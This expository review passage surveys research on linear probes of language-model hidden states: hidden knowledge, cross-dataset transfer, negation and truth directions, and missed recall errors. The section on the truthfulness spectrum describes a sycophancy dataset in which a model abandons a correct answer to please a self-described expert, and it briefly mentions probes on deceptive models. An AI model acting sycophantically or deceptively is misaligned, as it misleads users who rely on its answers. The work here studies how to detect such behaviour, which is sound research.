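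People labeled the probe's training data or supplied the answers used to label it, so if that data contained the test facts, the probe's ranking might reflect what it learned in training instead of what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues therefore removed every test question from the training set. For marriages, they also removed reversed facts, so that the probe could not learn the answer to "Who is B married to?" from "Who is A married to?" Training on 1,000 questions worked almost as well as training on 2,000, which suggests that the probe learned a general pattern instead of storing individual facts.

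The probe's training data included only questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding. Each question came with that answer and a wrong one, and the probe had to tell them apart. The wrong answers were sampled at a temperature of 2, which produces much less probable text, so the probe may also have learned to prefer answers to which the model assigns a high probability. That preference can't explain the 9 percent of cases described above, in which the model was very unlikely to generate the answer that the probe ranked first.

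So the labels are unlikely to have supplied the facts, but they may have taught the probe what right answers tend to look like. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) tested this on logic problems in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as hidden states did. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the visible features reached an AUC of 0.947 and the hidden states 0.818. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. A short answer such as "Caerleon" contains far fewer visible clues, so the result is more a reason to run the same check on trivia questions than evidence that the trivia probes fail it.

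In their main experiment, Villuri and colleagues asked the model whether given conclusions followed from their premises. Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, answered "yes" for all 1,200 conclusions, although half were invalid. A probe on its hidden states reached an AUC of 0.964, even on types of argument absent from the probe's training data. Part of this came from the plausibility of the conclusions themselves, since a probe still reached 0.817 when the model was given no premises. The premises mattered far more when an invalid conclusion used the same words as the valid one with the roles swapped. In those cases, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them.

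Most of the information in this apparently extreme case of hidden knowledge was already in the model's output. The difference between its logits for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. The model favored "yes" every time, but by a larger margin when the conclusion was valid. Moving the cutoff between the two answers raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the logits reached an AUC of 0.980 and the probe 0.989. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits.

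That conclusion goes further than their experiment supports. The premises were in the prompt, so the models had to reason from supplied text but didn't have to recall anything. A misplaced cutoff also can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because $K$ compares answers to the same question, and adding a constant to all the scores doesn't change their order. The experiment does show that a model's wrong answers can make its output probabilities seem much less informative than they are. It also shows that a probe can make errors the model doesn't. The 4-billion-parameter model got 82 of the 1,200 cases wrong, and the probe gave the right verdict on 63 percent of them. But overall accuracy rose only from 93.2 to 95.0 percent, so the probe must have got about 30 cases wrong that the model had right.

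### Hidden states from a different model

If a probe reveals what a particular model knows, it should work best on that model's own hidden states. Two studies from October 2026 probed a different model's hidden states instead. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave a second model, which they call the observer, a document, a question and another model's finished response. They averaged the observer's hidden states over the response and trained a linear probe on them to detect statements that the document did not support. The training set contained about 15,000 human-annotated responses from six models, including GPT-4, whose hidden states are not public.

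Four observers with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached AUCs of 0.879 to 0.894. These figures partly reflect differences in how often the six models made errors. Within the responses of a single model, the best observer averaged 0.857. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the same observers directly whether the response contained anything unsupported, the AUC was only 0.418 to 0.728, though they tried only one prompt and regard these figures as a lower bound. The observers' hidden states thus revealed more than their answers did, even about text they had not written. The study does not compare observers with the hidden states of the model that wrote the response, so it can't show whether using an observer loses anything.

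Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, trained classifiers to locate the token at which an unsupported passage begins in Mistral 7B's responses. The classifiers used either Mistral's own hidden states or those of SmolLM2, a model about a quarter of the size. The best classifier's area under the precision-recall curve, a measure suited to rare events, was 0.242 with SmolLM2's states and 0.221 with Mistral's. Guessing would score 0.005. SmolLM2's states did better with three of the five classifier designs and worse with the two simplest. The test set contained only 57 such tokens and each classifier had one training run, so a difference of 0.02 could easily be chance.

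In both tests, the responses were supposed to follow a supplied document. An observer that has the document can check a response against it without any information about what the first model had stored. A question like the one about the Welsh town comes with no document, so an observer can help only if it has the fact itself or can tell that the question is hard. These two studies therefore provide little evidence about recalled facts.

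*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, using hidden states produced from the question by either that model or another of similar size. On complete test sets of trivia and other factual recall questions, the other model's hidden states worked about as well as the model's own for two of the three models. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result for larger models trained to predict whether answers to exam questions were right. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness better than Llama3-70B did.

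Ashuach and colleagues suspected that other models' hidden states predict a model's correctness well because models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. On factual questions, any two of their models were both right or both wrong about 80 percent of the time. When they tested the probes only on questions where the two models differed, a model's own hidden states had a significant advantage in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset. The advantage was small, at most 0.034 in AUC (averaged over layers) after they added a 32-billion-parameter model to the comparison. This test also puts the other model's hidden states at a disadvantage, because any sign in them that the other model will succeed now points to the wrong prediction. But the same test showed no advantage on mathematics problems, so the method does not automatically produce one.

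A model's hidden states therefore seem to hold some information that other models lack about its own recall of facts. These probes read only the question, so that information concerns whether the model will answer correctly. Choosing "Blaenavon" over "Caerleon" requires information about the answers, which another model could also have if it had learned the same fact.

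## How far the probes transfer, and which errors they miss

In the experiments described so far, Orgad and colleagues trained and tested each probe on questions from the same dataset. A probe trained on trivia might therefore have learned to recognize correct answers in general, or only something specific to trivia. Earlier results suggested that probes might transfer. SAPLMA worked on topics absent from its training data, and Burns and colleagues reported that CCS probes transferred from one dataset to another.

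### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of the ten datasets and tested them on the others. For every test dataset, they read the token and layer that worked best for a probe trained on that dataset itself. They scored the results with

$$\max(\text{AUC},\ 1 - \text{AUC})$$

so that an AUC of 0.35 counts as 0.65. The idea is that a probe that ranks answers backwards has still found something related to correctness.

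Most of the scores were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence for a universal truth signal because the formula cannot give a score below 0.5. In a harder test, Orgad and colleagues compared the probes with their strongest output-probability baseline, the lowest logit among the exact answer tokens. Few of the transferred probes had a higher AUC than this baseline. A probe trained on one kind of task therefore usually detects errors on another kind no better than the model's own logits do.

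Most of the exceptions were pairs of datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA without documents and the film casts, all of which test recall of facts. They also transferred among Winobias, Winogrande and the dataset that asks whether one sentence follows from another, all of which Orgad and colleagues class as common-sense reasoning. The researchers could not explain why transfer from TriviaQA to Math differed from transfer from Math to TriviaQA.

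The evidence of transfer is better for factual recall than for common sense. With Mistral-7b-instruct, the baseline scores 0.74 to 0.77 on the three recall datasets, so a transferred probe has to be fairly good to beat it. On the three common-sense datasets, the baseline scores only 0.48 to 0.54, which even a weak probe can beat. A different baseline, the lowest logit in the whole response, reaches 0.61 on Winogrande. Subtracting the best baseline for each dataset would have reduced the common-sense probes' advantage.

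### From failed transfer to separate signals

Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms and no universal one. The experiment is convincing as a warning to anyone who wants to use these probes, because its design mostly favors transfer. A user with no labels for a new task would not know whether to reverse a probe's ranking, or which token and layer suit the task.

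Comparing AUCs gives only weak evidence about what happens inside the model, because two detectors can have the same AUC without using the same information. Suppose a probe and a logit score each rank 75 percent of answer pairs correctly. They may succeed on the same pairs or on largely different ones. If the pairs are largely different, the probe has picked up something that the logits lack. Combining the two scores would help tell these cases apart, but the paper reports no such test.

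A probe can also fail on a new task even when the model has a direction that works on both tasks. If several features predict correctness in the training data, the probe may learn one that doesn't work elsewhere. Negated statements are an example.

### Negation and the general truth direction

A truth direction is a direction in the space of hidden states along which true and false statements separate. Researchers disagree about whether models have a general one. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) recount in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that Marks and Tegmark found truth directions that generalized across topics and sentence structures. Levinstein and Herrmann, however, found that SAPLMA's classifiers failed on negated versions of their training statements. A classifier may judge "The city of Paris is in France" correctly but misjudge "The city of Paris is not in Australia".

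Bürger and colleagues proposed an explanation that accommodates both findings. They describe two directions, a general one that separates true from false statements whatever the wording, and a polarity-dependent one that reverses when the statement is negative. To see how this could mislead a probe, let $g$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Let $p$ equal $g$ for plain statements and $-g$ for negated ones. A probe trained only on plain statements cannot tell $g$ from $p$, and might settle on the score

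$$s = g + 2p$$

On plain statements, the probe outputs 3 for true and −3 for false. On negated statements, it outputs −1 for true and 1 for false, so it scores every false negated statement above every true one, and its AUC is 0. Training on both kinds of statement would make $g$ the only reliable feature, and a probe that used it would work on both.

Poulis and colleagues found this reversal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on other plain statements. But its AUC on negated statements was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10 and recovered only in the middle layers. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about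 33 percent, and in later layers the general direction accounted for the larger share. Some of the disagreement about negation may therefore come from probing different layers.

This reversal is also a problem for the mirrored score, which turns an AUC near 0 into a score near 1. A probe that gets almost every negated statement backwards would therefore count as transferring almost perfectly.

Other changes to the statements caused problems for the probes even in later layers. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France", followed by a list. At layer 25, a probe trained on lists of two cities scored only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the hidden states contained information that the first probe missed. With only two cities, the model can check each one separately and doesn't have to count. Placing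 the question "Is the following correct?" before a statement also changed the probes. For simple facts, the directions found with and without the question were almost perpendicular. All these tests used supplied statements and models with at most 9 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for a larger model's own answers.

### Training on several domains at once

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, looked for a shared direction by training one probe on many kinds of truth. They used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, with statements about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics, as well as two kinds of lying. In the sycophancy set, the model first answers an exam question, then abandons its answer when a user who claims expertise prefers another. In the expectation-inverted set, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be a dishonest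 person, so a true statement counts as a lie.

Probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement worked well on the other four, but their AUC was only about 0.55 on both kinds of lying. A probe trained on the inverted lies did even worse on ordinary statements, with an AUC of about 0.28. But one probe trained on all the domains did well on every one, about as well as the best single-domain probe.

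The poor transfer is partly due to the labels of the inverted set, where a perfect detector of literal truth would have an AUC of 0. The failure on sycophancy is more informative, and it seems to depend on how the model was trained. Probes trained on four of the statement types scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version of the model, versus 0.62 in the chat version.

The joint probe shows that failed transfer does not rule out a shared direction, because training on several domains can find a direction that training on one misses. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) makes a similar point about models that deceive. A probe trained only on honest contexts can rank false statements above true ones, while one trained on both honest and deceptive contexts ranks them correctly.

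A successful joint probe does not prove that the model has one general representation of truth. Ying and colleagues trained and tested the probe on the same domains, so their result doesn't show whether it would work on a new one. They cite work by Liu and colleagues in which training on more than 40 datasets did give robust transfer across tasks. The joint probe could also be adding up several separate directions. If one direction marks truth in logic and another marks it in fiction, and each varies little in the other domain, their sum will work in both.

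Ying and colleagues suggest this explanation after a steering experiment in which they pushed the hidden states of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model along different directions. Most domain-specific directions made the model favor correct answers, while the general direction had the opposite effect. The effects were small, and the test used only factual questions, which may have favored directions learned from facts.

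They think models contain truth directions that differ in how general they are. They extracted five mutually perpendicular directions from the combined data, and each separated true from false in all the domains. After removing these five, they still found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance in the others. The phrase "the truth direction" is therefore misleading even where general information about truth exists. The results are also consistent with both Marks and Tegmark's claim that some directions generalize widely and Orgad and colleagues' claim that a probe trained on one dataset often won't find them.

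### Changes within a single task

When a probe fails on a new dataset, the cause could be the skill tested, the topic, the style or how the wrong answers were written. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tried to separate these causes using medical exam questions. They paired each of 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US licensing exam, with a right and a wrong answer. A language model then rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a clinician's notes and casual internet writing.

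They trained probes on the textbook versions with four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. On new MedQA questions in the same style, the average AUC was 0.775. The table shows how much the AUC fell when one thing changed.

| What changed | Average drop in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | 0.03 |
| Writing style | 0.10 |
| Dataset: medical questions from MMLU | 0.12 |
| Dataset: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | 0.21 |

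On MedMCQA, the probes were not far above chance. Rewriting 100 of its questions in the format of MedQA barely changed the AUC, which went from 0.561 to 0.559. A probe trained on MedMCQA also did poorly on MedQA, scoring 0.607, so the difficulty of MedMCQA for these models may not fully explain the result. Mishra and colleagues suspect that the two datasets differ in how their wrong answers were written, but they inferred this by ruling out other explanations and did not test it.

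All three datasets consist of multiple-choice medical questions, so a shared skill does not guarantee transfer. The "skill-specific" label may make these signals seem more clearly separated than they are. Mishra and colleagues also found that the probes repeatedly classified correct statements containing a negative as incorrect, and that these errors were among their most confident mistakes.

### Recall and truth

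Even within one dataset, some errors are much harder to detect than others. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* argues that hidden states mainly show whether a model is recalling stored associations, which can produce wrong answers as well as right ones. The paper's example is Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. The same association could help a model complete a true sentence about his life there and lead it to say that he was born there. (He was born in Honolulu. In the paper's version, the true sentence is that he studied in Chicago, but in fact he taught there and studied elsewhere.)

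To test this, the researchers gave LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 prompts about people's parents, spouses and birth dates, such as "The name of the father of [subject] is". When a model answered wrongly, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they move apart. An error counts as associated if

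$$\text{JS}(P, P_{\text{blocked}}) > \tau$$

where $P$ and $P_{\text{blocked}}$ are the output distributions before and after blocking, and $\tau$ is the average divergence for correct answers. All other errors count as unassociated. For LLaMA-3-8B, 1,406 of the 8,787 errors were associated.

The researchers then trained separate detectors to tell each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives their AUCs for LLaMA-3-8B.

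| Detector | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Probe, last token of the person's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

Associated errors are also more common for famous people, making up 14 percent of answers about the people with the most Wikipedia page views but only 1 percent for those with the fewest. A probe may therefore do worst on subjects that users often ask about. Tests with implausible errors can hide this weakness. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* points out that SAPLMA's false sentences include "The zebra uses flying for locomotion".

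Training a model to decline questions it would get wrong met the same difficulty. After the researchers trained LLaMA-3-8B to refuse when it would have made an unassociated error, it refused 82 percent of such questions. But it refused only 28 percent of the questions on which it would have made an associated error, slightly less than the 29.5 percent it refused among questions it had answered correctly. Training on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for those errors only from 28 to 33 percent.

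These results support the claim that hidden states mainly reflect recall, but they also show that hidden states reflect more than recall. An AUC of 0.69 is well above chance, and the answer's probability was useless on the same errors, so the hidden states must contain some information about correctness that the probability lacks. Recall may also help explain the transfer results of Orgad and colleagues. A probe that mostly learns how strongly a model is recalling something could work on other factual datasets without doing much better than the logits on unrelated tasks. Neither paper tests this explanation directly.

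The experiment does not directly test the exact-answer probe either. The researchers cite Orgad and colleagues as the source of the last-token probe, but describe its input as the final token's hidden state at the last layer. Elsewhere in the paper, "last token" means the end of the prompt, just before the model answers. If it means the same here, the probe uses no tokens from the answer and would be closest to the end-of-question probe of Orgad and colleagues, which usually did worse than their exact-answer probe. Using only the last layer may have weakened the probe further.

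A probe that reads the answer might catch more associated errors. The exact-answer probe sometimes picked the right answer even when the model mostly repeated a wrong one. Some of those repeated errors probably came from strong associations, but Orgad and colleagues did not sort them by cause. Luo and colleagues combined attention blocking with a probe on the exact answer, but they did not sort errors by cause either. Running the exact-answer probe on the associated errors would show whether it catches more of them.
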